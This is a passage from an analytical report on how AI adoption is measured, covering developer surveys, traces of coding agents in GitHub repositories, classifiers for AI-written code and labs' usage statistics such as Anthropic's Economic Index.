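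Payment records miss several kinds of use. Free versions of chatbots leave no transaction. An employee's personal subscription does not appear unless the company pays for it through Ramp. AI features in other software do not appear either, because the company pays the software maker and not an AI provider. In the UK, the ONS found that free software was the most common way to access AI in industries including manufacturing, retail and hospitality, so payment records miss more use in some industries than in others.

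The records can also overstate use, since a business with a single forgotten subscription counts as much as one that spends millions on tokens. Ramp's data are better for tracking competition between suppliers. They show that growth in the share of businesses paying OpenAI levelled off after 2025, while Anthropic's share grew faster in early 2026 and became the largest of any supplier in the index. A company can pay both, so the suppliers' shares do not add up to the overall rate.

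The order of industries is less reliable. In Ramp's data, a larger share of businesses pay for AI in retail than in health care and social assistance. The Census Bureau's survey shows the reverse, with about 14% of retailers using AI in the survey ending 3 May 2026, compared with 21.9% of health care and social assistance businesses. If US retailers rely on free tools as British ones do, payment data would understate retail's use of AI, so free tools could not explain the difference. Doctors' offices may get AI as part of the software they already use for patient records, or the retailers that choose Ramp may be unusually keen to buy technology.

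## Measuring how many developers use assistants, and how often

In surveys between mid-2025 and mid-2026, 79% to 90% of the software developers who responded said they currently used AI, about twice the rate that the Real-Time Population Survey found among US workers.

Four organisations produce most of these figures. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, received about 49,000 responses to its annual survey in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. JetBrains, which makes programming software, runs two surveys. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) covers its AI Pulse survey of January 2026, and *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers its larger Developer Ecosystem Survey of May to July. SlashData, a market research company, summarises six waves of its survey in *Progression of how developers engage with AI* (2026). DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud,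 surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals, as Salva reported in *How are developers using AI?* (2025). DORA's *Survey Questions* gives the wording of its questions.

Quotation marks in the table show exact wording.

| Survey | Respondents | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 33,662 people who answered this question | "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" | 78.5% |
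| Stack Overflow, 2026 | Part of a sample of 30,903 | "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" | 83% |
| JetBrains, AI Pulse, Jan 2026 | Over 10,000 professional developers | Regular use of any AI tool for coding and development at work | 90% |
| JetBrains, Developer Ecosystem Survey, May to July 2026 | Over 15,000 professional developers | Use of coding agents at work at least weekly | 90% |
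| SlashData, first quarter of 2026 | Professional developers | Any work with AI models, tools or services | 88% |
| DORA, 2025 | Nearly 5,000 technology professionals | "Do you currently use AI tools as part of your work?" | 90% |

The 83% figure is second-hand and comes from a summary by Ardan Labs, a training and consulting company, titled *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). DORA's 90% covers other workers as well as developers, since the job titles its survey offered included product manager, designer and sales professional.

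The surveys also recruit respondents differently. Stack Overflow relies mainly on its own website, blog and email list. For the AI Pulse, JetBrains advertised on Instagram and on Zhihu, a Chinese platform, and drew about 16% of responses from its own research panel. It left AI out of the publicity to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics. Stack Overflow's publicity did mention AI. *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) asked readers whether they were "AI-pilled, curious or wary, or sharpening pitchforks". SlashData's public summary gives neither a sample size nor a recruitment method.

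### How wording moves the headline

Stack Overflow reported in 2025 that 84% of survey respondents were using AI tools or planning to; 78.5% were already using them, and 5.3% planned to start soon. The combined figure understates the growth in use. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the combined figure rose 8 points from 76% in 2024, while current use rose about 17 points, from 62% to 79%. Many of the people planning to use AI tools in 2024 had presumably started by 2025.

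Some of that 17-point rise may come from a change in the survey's answer options. Before 2025, developers could report current use only by answering yes. Stack Overflow then split that answer into daily, weekly, and "monthly or infrequently", and 13.7% chose the last. Someone who tries a chatbot twice a year might have answered no to the earlier question. If everyone who chose "monthly or infrequently" would have answered no, the 2025 rate would be 64.8%, barely above 2024. That assumption is extreme, so it gives an upper limit on the effect of the new options.

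The kind of tool counted affects the measured adoption rate even more. In JetBrains' January survey, 90% of developers regularly used some AI tool for development at work. 74% used a specialised tool, such as a coding assistant or agent, and another 16% used only general tools such as ChatGPT. In SlashData's figures for the same quarter, 88% of professional developers worked with AI in some way, which includes building it into applications, while 79% used AI-assisted tools, 53% put coding questions to chatbots and 42% used AI tools or agents inside their coding environment. Depending on the definition, these two surveys put AI adoption among developers in early 2026 anywhere from 42% to 90%.

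Survey results differ most for agents. In late April 2026, 59% of the 1,100 people who answered a short survey for Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) used agents at work, and 50% used them at least weekly. Within three months, JetBrains found that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at least weekly. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey had defined agents as autonomous software that needs little or no human intervention, whereas JetBrains counted use "in one form or another". JetBrains' figure also includes many light users. Its *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) classifies 23% of developers as "manual coders", who on average have agents write only about a tenth of their code.

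Stack Overflow seems to have swapped two of the 2025 answers in the April survey's comparison chart. The chart shows the share of people who used only non-autonomous AI tools falling from 37% to 16%. But according to the 2025 results page, about 14% used AI only for completion, and 38% had no plans to use agents. With the labels corrected, the share using AI but not agents hardly changed, going from about 14% to 16%.

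### How often, and for which tasks

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 47.1% of respondents used AI tools daily, which was 60% of those who used them at all. Among professional developers, the daily rate was 50.6%. It was higher among those with one to five years of work experience (55.5%) than among those with more than ten (47.3%).

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. Since 83% of respondents use AI of any kind, these daily users make up at most 61% of all respondents. Comparing 73% with the previous year's 47.1% would suggest a rise of 26 points, but using 61% gives a rise of at most about 14.

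The same problem affects hours of use. Among daily users, 31% spent four or more hours a day with AI tools, 24% spent two to four and 26% spent one to two. Stack Overflow reports on its main results page that 80% of all respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, but this appears to be the share of daily users. Even if everyone who uses AI did so daily, the share of all respondents could not exceed about 67%.

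DORA asked how many hours people had interacted with AI on their most recent day at work, which is easier to recall than a typical day. The median was two hours. Google described 65% of respondents as relying on AI heavily, but a breakdown in BestHub's *How AI is Revolutionizing Software Development* indicates that this includes the 37% of respondents who chose "a moderate amount", the middle of the five-point scale.

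Stack Overflow's 2025 survey has the most detail on tasks, but its percentages are easy to misread. Respondents sorted 13 tasks into five groups, from "currently mostly AI" to "don't plan to use AI". Each published percentage is a share of the people who put at least one task in that group, and these bases range from 11,202 to 25,349 people. Multiplying each percentage by its base recovers the number of people, and for every task the five groups add up to about 30,000. For writing code, the share who currently use AI mostly or partly is therefore

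$$\frac{0.169 \times 11{,}202 + 0.590 \times 20{,}991}{30{,}486} = 47\%$$

The same calculation for other tasks gives:

| Task, 2025 | Mostly or partly done with AI now | No plans to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for answers | 59% | 16% |
| Writing code | 47% | 24% |
| Debugging or fixing code | 40% | 30% |
| Testing code | 26% | 37% |
| Committing and reviewing code | 20% | 50% |
| Project planning | 16% | 59% |
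| Deployment and monitoring | 10% | 65% |

In its own text, Stack Overflow reports resistance of 76% for deployment and monitoring and 69% for project planning, because it calculates the percentages from the smaller base. The tasks rank in the same order with either base.

The shares of developers using AI for particular tasks can't be compared directly across years. In 2024, Stack Overflow asked people to tick the tasks they used AI for, and 82% ticked writing code. In 2026, it reported 67% for generating code in familiar areas, 61% for debugging, and 20% for deploying, operating or troubleshooting live systems. Ardan Labs reports 58% for writing or improving tests, and its shares for code generation and debugging are two or three points higher than Stack Overflow's.

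JetBrains measured intensity more directly by asking developers what percentage of the code they produced for work the previous month was fully generated by agents, written with some AI assistance, or written without any. The averages were 47%, 38% and 27%, respectively. They add up to 112% because developers chose from ranges and JetBrains used the midpoints. Scaling them to add up to 100% puts the agents' share at about 42%. Answers varied widely, and only about 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code.

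### The break in Stack Overflow's series

Stack Overflow's 2026 figures for professional developers are based on a different question and a different definition of "professional" from the earlier ones, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The question now asks about use "in your role at work" rather than "in your development process", and respondents tick the kinds of tool they use. Stack Overflow also stopped asking people whether they were developers by profession, so for 2026 Our World in Data counts people who create code as a primary part of their job.

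The changes could push the rate in either direction. The phrase "in your role at work" excludes hobby projects and study, which should lower the rate. A list of tools to tick should raise it by reminding people of what they have used. The new definition of a professional can include data analysts who write code all day but wouldn't call themselves developers, and can exclude engineering managers who consider themselves developers.

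A chart should therefore show 2023 to 2025 and 2026 as separate lines, with both questions and both populations in the notes, and analysts should not calculate a growth rate across the gap. The best way to bridge it would be to ask a random half of respondents the old question and the other half the new one, then use the difference to measure the effect of the wording. Stack Overflow publishes individual answers, so analysts can also account for the change in population by comparing people whom both definitions would cover, such as full-time employees with the same job title, if both surveys recorded those details. The change in the question would still affect that comparison.

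A cruder method uses the growth rate from another survey. SlashData found that the share of professional developers who did not work with AI halved in a year, from 24% to 12% in early 2026. If non-use had also halved among Stack Overflow's respondents, from 21.5%, the 2026 rate of use would have been about 89% instead of 83%. The six-point difference is a rough estimate of the combined effect of the new question and a different set of respondents. It is too rough to use as a correction, because SlashData counts more activities as working with AI, but it suggests that the apparent rise of 4.5 points understates the real one.

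### When nearly everyone says yes

Once nine in ten developers say they use AI assistants, the rate can rise by ten points at most, and differences in wording and sampling can shift survey results by at least that much. In a talk published by IT Revolution, a presenter of DORA's 2025 findings said the team would stop asking whether developers use AI the following year, comparing the question to asking whether people use a computer at work.

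Other indicators still have plenty of room to move. In Stack Overflow's surveys, daily use of agents rose from 14% in mid-2025 to 37% in April 2026. JetBrains' figures for particular tools changed even faster:

| Share of developers using the tool at work | January 2026 | May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
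| Google Antigravity | 6% | 6% |
| JetBrains' own AI tools | 11% | 9% |

The two columns come from different surveys, the AI Pulse and the Developer Ecosystem Survey. Both cover the same job roles in the same eight languages, with quotas for each region. JetBrains weighted both by region and familiarity with its products, but it also weighted the AI Pulse by coding experience and the Developer Ecosystem Survey by employment status and programming language.

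These differences are unlikely to explain Claude Code's rise. If the second sample had contained more AI enthusiasts, most tools should have gained users, yet Copilot and Cursor lost them. The 2025 edition of the Developer Ecosystem Survey, a closer match, put Claude Code at roughly 3%, so the evidence for its rise to 39% in a year does not depend on the AI Pulse. Random samples of this size would have a margin of error under one percentage point, though neither sample was random.

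Stack Overflow's 2026 results provide a rough check on JetBrains' figures. Stack Overflow reports that 66% of AI users used coding agents and that 66% chose Claude Code as an agent. If the second 66% is a share of agent users, and 83% of respondents use AI, Claude Code reached about 36% of all respondents, close to JetBrains' 39%. But the same calculation gives 32% for Copilot, well above JetBrains' 21%, so the agreement on Claude Code may be partly luck.

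Each survey questioned different people, so the table measures only the net change for each tool and doesn't show that Copilot's former users moved to Claude Code. Measuring switching requires surveying the same developers again or asking them which tool they used before. JetBrains collected partial evidence by asking developers which tool they used most. Claude Code was the main tool for 31% of developers, or about four in five of those who used it at work, so most of its users were not merely trying it out.

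### Who answers, and what weighting can repair

All the organisations that run these surveys have something to sell. JetBrains sells AI tools and programming software that hosts other companies' agents. Google sells AI models and cloud computing, and SlashData sells research to companies that make AI and developer tools. Stack Overflow has mixed interests, because it licenses its data to AI developers but chatbots now answer questions that used to bring people to its site. These interests probably affect which findings the organisations put in their headlines more than they affect the underlying answers. JetBrains, for example, published a decline in the use of its own AI tools. Readers can check headlines most easily when the raw data are public, as Stack Overflow's are.

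It is harder to check who takes part in the survey. Stack Overflow reports that 64% of people visit its site less for simple questions, so the developers who rely most on AI may now be the least likely to see the invitation, which would lower the estimate. Skipped questions could raise it, because the respondents who answer questions about AI may care more about the subject. The share who answered the question on attitudes to AI fell from 68% in 2025 to 47% in 2026.

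A survey's regional mix also affects its results. JetBrains found that 32% to 35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea had agents write more than 80% of their code, compared with around 16% in Europe and the UK. A sample with equal numbers from the two regions would give about 25%, and one with nine Europeans for every East Asian would give about 18%. Weighting can correct for this by counting answers from underrepresented regions more heavily, but the surveyor needs to know how many developers each region has, which JetBrains has to estimate. Weighting also cannot add answers from people who could not take part. Stack Overflow's survey software blocks Iran and Cuba, among other places, and some users in China may have trouble reaching it.

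Nor can weighting remove a selection effect that operates inside every group. JetBrains acknowledges in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) that users of its products may have been more likely to respond, and it weights for this because it asks about those products and can estimate how common they are. No one has an independent count of developers who use AI, which is what the surveys are trying to measure. If the true rate is $p$ and AI users are $r$ times as likely to respond as non-users, a survey will find

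$$\frac{rp}{rp + (1-p)}$$

If 80% of developers use AI assistants and those users are 2.25 times as likely as non-users to answer a survey, the survey will show 90% usage. Weighting the answers by region or experience won't correct this error if the imbalance is the same in every region and at every level of experience. Measuring AI use from traces in code repositories avoids this problem because developers don't have to volunteer an answer.

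## Counting AI-assisted code in repositories and tool logs

Counts based on code miss some use too, because agents leave different traces and developers can switch many of them off.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) explains how to find the traces that coding agents leave on GitHub. To learn which file names, signatures and labels each agent leaves, researchers read its documentation and inspect projects that use it. They then search GitHub for each pattern and drop those that return too few results or too many false ones. Finally, they check the files, commits and pull requests in a list of projects for the remaining patterns.

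| Trace | Example | What it misses | What it wrongly counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| File that configures or instructs an agent | `CLAUDE.md`, `.cursor/` | Projects whose developers keep these files out of the repository | Projects that set up an agent and then stopped using it |
| Co-author line in a commit | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | Agents that don't sign, and developers who switch signing off or commit by hand | Commits that a person mostly wrote or rewrote |
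| Bot account as author | `google-labs-jules[bot]` | Agents that commit under the developer's name | Ordinary bots, unless researchers filter them out |
| Branch name or label on a pull request | `codex/` | Agents that commit without a pull request | Commits that a person added to the same pull request |

Counting only one kind of trace can miss nearly all of a coding agent's activity. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to autumn 2025. Only 3.3% of these commits were detectable from a bot account. Counting only pull requests would have missed 79% of the projects with Claude Code commits. Codex works mainly through pull requests, so counting only commits would have missed almost every project that used it.

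The traces also change when vendors change their software. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that three consecutive releases of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor changed the default setting for naming Copilot as co-author. A jump in Copilot's signed commits could therefore reflect an editor update rather than a change in how people work.

### "Agentic Much?" and its successor

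For *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues searched about 130,000 of GitHub's hundreds of millions of projects for 196 patterns from 63 agents. Each project had at least 10 stars (which users give to projects they like or want to follow), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, as well as some activity in the previous three months. They left out forks, which are copies of other projects. Their sample therefore consists of fairly substantial projects that have attracted some attention.

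They estimated that 15% to 19% of these projects had traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025. A run at the end of that month gave 15.9% to 22.6%, and the February 2026 run gave the 22% to 29% reported earlier.

The lower figure counts projects with a trace. In February, 10% of projects had agent files in the repository. Another 2% had no such files but named them in `.gitignore`, a list of files to keep out of the repository. A further 10% had traces only in commits or pull requests.

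The upper figure adds an estimate of hidden use. Only 61% of the projects with agent files, including those that merely listed them in `.gitignore`, also had traces in their commits. If commits reveal the same fraction of adopters among the other projects, the 12,951 adopters found there stand for about 21,220. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate an animal population, by catching animals twice and seeing how many turn up both times:

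$$\frac{\text{projects with file traces} \times \text{projects with commit traces}}{\text{projects with both}} = \frac{15{,}467 \times 22{,}391}{9{,}440} \approx 36{,}687$$

That is 28.7% of the sample. The method assumes that the two kinds of trace are independent. Developers who hide one probably tend to hide the other, which would make even 28.7% too low. But developers on some projects with agent files and no agent commits have presumably stopped using agents, which would make the adjustment too large. Robbes and colleagues think an undercount is more likely.

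They also checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests that their patterns had flagged. They found no clear errors among the files, eight among the commits and one among the pull requests, along with some borderline cases. But they drew these samples only from projects with traces in both files and commits, where agent use is most certain. The error rate may be higher in projects with only one kind of trace.

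Young projects were the most likely to have agent files or list them in `.gitignore`. About 26% of projects up to about a year old did so, compared with 8% of those more than a decade old. Larger projects were also more likely to do so, with a rate of 16% in the largest tenth by lines of code and 7% in the smallest, but they used agents for a smaller share of their commits. Adoption was well above average in projects about AI, blockchains and some web frameworks, and below average in network programming and Minecraft projects. Almost every large topic area had some adoption.

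The median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines, compared with 11 for commits classed as human and 4 for ordinary bots. In a sample of 790 Claude Code commits, 36% added features, 30% fixed bugs and 7% were routine maintenance such as updating build scripts. Robbes and colleagues compare these figures with an earlier study of human commits, which found 17% features, 27% fixes and 31% maintenance. Part of the difference may arise because agents are most common in young projects, which have more features left to build.

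In June 2026 the same team published a follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same patterns to 12,794 projects started after 29 August 2025. By early April 2026, 72% to 76% of these projects had adopted agents, compared with 26% to 33% of the older projects, which the team re-examined at the same time.

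October's 15% to 19% and April's 72% to 76% come from samples of different projects, so they do not show that adoption quadrupled in six months. When the team measured both samples in the same month, the new projects were still more than twice as likely to use agents. Most of the gap is therefore due to differences between the projects rather than change over time.

The entry requirements also favour agents in the new sample. An old project had years to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines, but a new one had about seven months at most, and agents help projects get there quickly. Suppose that 40% of all new projects used agents and that those projects were four times as likely as the rest to qualify. The sample would then show

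$$\frac{4 \times 0.40}{4 \times 0.40 + 0.60} = 73\%$$

Nobody knows the real ratio. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may select too many projects built with agents. Many of the new projects are also tools for coding agents, and the developers of such tools are an unusual group.

The older sample is closer to a time series because it covers nearly the same projects in each run. Its lower estimate rose from 15.9% in October to 22.2% in February and 26.5% in April. The estimate still tends to rise because of how adoption is defined, since a project permanently counts as an adopter after one agent commit since January 2025. The team also added agents to its search between the first run and the later ones. Pooling both April samples puts the lower estimate at about 31%, since new projects make up only 9% of the total.

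The new projects also contain signs of undisclosed agent use. Commits classed as human added a median of 29 lines, compared with 10 in the older projects. Robbes and colleagues consider it implausible that people began writing so much more, and suspect that many are unsigned agent work. But developers may also write larger commits when starting a project, so commit size alone isn't enough to confirm agent use.

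### Newer counts of commits and pull requests

A project counts as an adopter whether agents wrote one commit or all of them. Horikawa and colleagues collected every commit to the main branch of 1,226 long-established projects. Between June 2025 and August 2026, about 6% of the commits not made by ordinary bots carried the signature of one of five agents, mostly Claude Code. Yet 74% of the projects had at least one Claude Code commit. The 74% is weak evidence of adoption in general, because the researchers chose only projects where an agent had already opened a pull request. The 6% excludes Codex, whose commits the researchers' rules could not identify.

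Pull requests give a higher figure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traceable AI use in 17.2% of the pull requests that developers and agents submitted to about 1,150 repositories in the second quarter of 2026. The gap between 6% and 17% doesn't measure growth, because the two counts cover different projects, periods, agents and units.

### Classifiers trained on code

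A classifier can in principle detect AI-written code that carries no signature, including code from line-by-line completion or a chatbot. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) built one for Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of a program. They started with functions known to be written by people, most of them from 2018, before capable coding models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. They then trained the classifier on these pairs of human and AI functions that did the same job.

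The classifier gave a randomly chosen AI-written function a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one 96% of the time on examples held back from training. Daniotti and colleagues then applied it to GitHub functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of Python functions by US contributors in December 2024, compared with 24.3% in Germany, 21.6% in India and 11.7% in China. China's figure may be distorted because many programmers there use another platform, Gitee.

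The version of *Who is using AI to code?* published in *Science* (2026) gives the US share as "currently" 29%, but that figure is for the end of 2024, before most coding agents were available. Complexity Science Hub's press release, *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, gives the correct date but applies the result to all new software functions in the US, although the study covered only public Python code.

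The classifier's main weakness is that its AI examples came from three OpenAI models of 2023 and 2024. Its accuracy could be quite different on code by later models, or on AI code that a person has edited. The estimates do start near zero in 2020, which suggests the classifier rarely mistakes older human code for AI code.

Horikawa and colleagues tested how well classifiers recognise agents' commits after the signatures are removed. The best classifier ranked a random agent commit above a random human one 86% of the time. But agents had written only 5.9% of the commits, so even a modest error rate on human commits produced many false alarms. At least two thirds of the commits that the classifiers flagged as agent work had originally carried no agent signature. Some of these may have been unsigned agent work, since the researchers could label commits only by their signatures.

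The classifiers relied more on long commit messages and large changes than on the code itself. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a typical human one, but a vendor could remove that difference with a software update. One method did little better than chance on Claude Code after training only on other agents.

### Correcting a count for detection error

Researchers can correct a count if they know two properties of the detector. Sensitivity is the share of AI-assisted items it finds, and specificity is the share of other items it correctly leaves alone. If the true share is $p$, the detector flags

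$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Daniotti and colleagues apply the same correction to their estimates. To see its effect, take an observed share of 17%, about the figure for pull requests in 2026, and assume a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%:

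$$\frac{0.17 + 0.99 - 1}{0.60 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.16}{0.59} \approx 27\%$$

Out of 1,000 pull requests, 271 would involve AI. The detector would find 163 of those and wrongly flag 7 of the other 729, so it would flag 170 in total.

The estimated true share depends heavily on sensitivity, which is the harder property to measure because undetected use is hard to count. The true share would be 41% if sensitivity were 40%, and 20% if it were 80%. The 61% overlap in *Agentic Much?* makes 60% a reasonable guess for commit traces, but that overlap applies to whole projects, and a project with many agent commits is easier to detect than a single pull request. The study's upper estimates already allow for hidden use, so applying the formula to them would correct for it twice.

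When AI use is rare, specificity matters more. With a sensitivity of 60%, an observed share of 6% is corrected to 8.5% if specificity is 99%, but to only 1.8% if it is 95%. The correction also fails if the detector's error rates in the field differ from those in the test. One classifier that Horikawa and colleagues tested had an 83% probability of ranking a Copilot commit above a human one, but this fell to 61% within ten months, so a correction using error rates from the first month would have been wrong by the last month.

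### What counts as AI-authored

Even with a perfect detector of AI-assisted code, researchers would have to decide what to count. Suppose a company adds 100,000 lines of code in a month, in 1,000 commits and 250 merged pull requests. Its developers type 50,000 lines, accept 10,000 from a completion tool and have agents write 40,000.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 5,000 suggestions accepted out of 20,000 shown | 25% |
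| Accepted suggestions as a share of lines | 10,000 of 100,000 lines | 10% |
| All lines that AI first wrote | 50,000 of 100,000 lines | 50% |
| Surviving lines | 30,000 of the 75,000 lines still unchanged a month later | 40% |
| Commits with an agent as co-author | 200 of 1,000 commits | 20% |
| Merged changes that include such a commit | 100 of 250 pull requests | 40% |
| Merged changes that an agent opened | 25 of 250 pull requests | 10% |

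All seven figures describe the same month's work. The acceptance rate is the easiest to misread because it is a share of suggestions, not of code, and developers write a great deal of code without any suggestion on the screen. Meta's early completion tool, CodeCompose, had an acceptance rate of 22% but generated 8% of the company's code, according to research that Robbes and colleagues cite.

Counting surviving lines excludes AI code that people soon delete or rewrite, but the result depends on how long the researcher waits. This method also treats a line as lost if someone only renames a variable in it. Commit counts give a one-line fix the same weight as a new module, so they understate AI's share of lines if agents make larger commits than people do. Many projects combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it. *Agentic Much?* counts the combined commit as AI-assisted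 if any part of it was.

Counts of merged changes depend on when an agent opens its pull request. As of October 2025, developers had merged 87% of Codex's pull requests and 63% of Copilot's. Codex tends to revise its code privately before submitting it, while Copilot opens a draft and revises it in public. Excluding drafts, Copilot's rate was 93%. Counting merged instead of submitted pull requests would therefore have lowered Copilot's share relative to Codex's, regardless of the quality of their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports submitted and merged work separately, in both pull requests and lines. The shares that AI labs announce for their own code depend on the same choices, so they can't be compared with other figures unless the labs also state how they counted.

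### Private logs and company code

Tool logs record much that never reaches a repository, including each prompt, each suggestion that a developer rejected, and each command that an agent ran with or without approval. They cover line-by-line completion as well as agents. An employer can also match the logs to a staff list to get a proper denominator for adoption rates, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues did at Microsoft, and can link the logs to each developer's output.

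Logs also have gaps. A vendor's log covers only its own product, so code that a developer pastes in from another company's chatbot looks like code they typed. A log of accepted suggestions doesn't show what happened to the code afterwards, unless someone traces the lines through the repository. Outsiders can rarely check these logs. For example, Codex keeps a detailed record of each session and links to it from the pull request, but the public can't open the link.

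Robbes and colleagues think companies are likely to use agents more than public projects do, because employers pay for subscriptions that volunteers would have to buy themselves. As evidence, they found agent files, or mentions of them in `.gitignore`, in 17% of the older public projects of 20 large organisations, compared with 12% of all older projects. The rates ranged from 2% at HashiCorp to 100% at ioBroker, which had moved all its projects to agents. Microsoft, which sells an agent, was at 26%. Among new projects, the large organisations had no lead. A company's public code may also differ from its internal code, where security rules can delay or forbid agents.

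Surveys suggest a larger gap. Professional developers in JetBrains' mid-2026 survey estimated agents' share of their work code at about 42%, after scaling, while traces of agents appeared in 17% of public pull requests, or 27% after the illustrative correction. The developers may have overestimated, and a share of code is not directly comparable to a share of pull requests. But if companies use agents more heavily than public projects do, more complete detection in public repositories would not remove all of the difference.

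## What labs' usage reports show about task types

Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish statistics from their logs of millions of private conversations and coding sessions. These statistics describe what people do with AI in more detail than surveys can. But each report covers only one company's customers, and most give percentages without totals.

### From a private conversation to a statistic

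For the March 2026 issue of the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February. They came from Claude.ai, its chat product, and from API traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic rather than through another company.

Researchers analyze the conversations with Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), a tool Anthropic described in August 2026. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the tool groups the answers into categories. The researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

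As one part of the Index, Claude matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the work people do in them. If a user asks for help with a program that crashes, Claude might match the conversation to correcting errors in programs, a task of computer programmers, and it would count towards "computer and mathematical" occupations. The label describes the task rather than the person, so the same request from a student or an accountant would get the same label.

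Claude also labels each conversation as work, personal use or coursework, judges whether it succeeded, and rates how much autonomy the user gave the AI, from 1 to 5. Another label marks each conversation as automation or augmentation. Automation includes handing over a whole task ("translate this document") and asking for a result and then for changes to it. Augmentation includes working through a task together, checking one's own work and learning. So when a user has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual version, the conversation counts as automation, even though the user read and judged each draft.

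The results depend on how researchers word their questions, and errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks. Three outside institutions that used the tool in spring 2026 tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because it has more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does.

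### Coding's share, September 2025 to June 2026

Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, the Index's closest category to coding, made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. Their share had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in API traffic since August 2025, the period covered in Anthropic's September 2025 issue.

Chat use also became more varied. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in November 2025, according to Anthropic's January 2026 issue, and 19% in February. The drop came partly from coding's smaller share and partly from changes in other uses. Coursework's share fell seven percentage points to 12%, personal use rose seven points to 42%, and work stayed at about 46%. In API traffic, the top ten tasks' share grew from 28% in August to 33% in February, with little change after November.

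The API figures are harder to interpret because much of the traffic now comes from Claude Code, which splits a coding job into many small calls. The Index labels each call as a separate task, so coding's share of API records probably overstates its share of the jobs people bring to the API.

Augmentation accounted for just over half of chat conversations in November and slightly more in February. API traffic was mostly automated, but the automated share fell sharply in February. The drop is surprising because Anthropic describes coding as moving from collaborative chat to more automated API workflows. It may have happened because Claude Code brought more traffic in which a developer gives instructions between steps.

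For the June 2026 issue, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling that shows use by the hour. The share of personal conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample balances weekdays and weekends, but one taken in mid-April would have made tax questions look far more common than they usually are.

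The June issue also adds a label for what each conversation produces, with more than 30 types of output. Explanations were the most common (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. That share can't be compared directly with February's 35%, because the February figure counts conversations about programming tasks, many of which may end in an explanation, and the June figure also covers Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

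Output labels let researchers compare the same kind of work across products. Half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produced a blog post or article took at least 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Across all conversations, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on the autonomy scale. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when producing the same kinds of output, and the rest came from their using Claude Code for different outputs.

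Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to a sample of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Many managers evidently use Claude for writing, analysis or coding, so the Index's occupational categories are a poor guide to users' jobs. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of US employment. The survey excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in about three weeks, so its finding that 86% of respondents work faster with AI applies to fairly regular users who chose to answer.

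As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic's page for the Index listed its latest update as 26 June. A separate study, Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), appeared on 5 November and analysed 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists seem to use Claude disproportionately for data analysis, but a share of sessions isn't directly comparable to a share of working time, and analysis sessions may be longer or shorter than others.

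### What happens in Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It includes only interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns.

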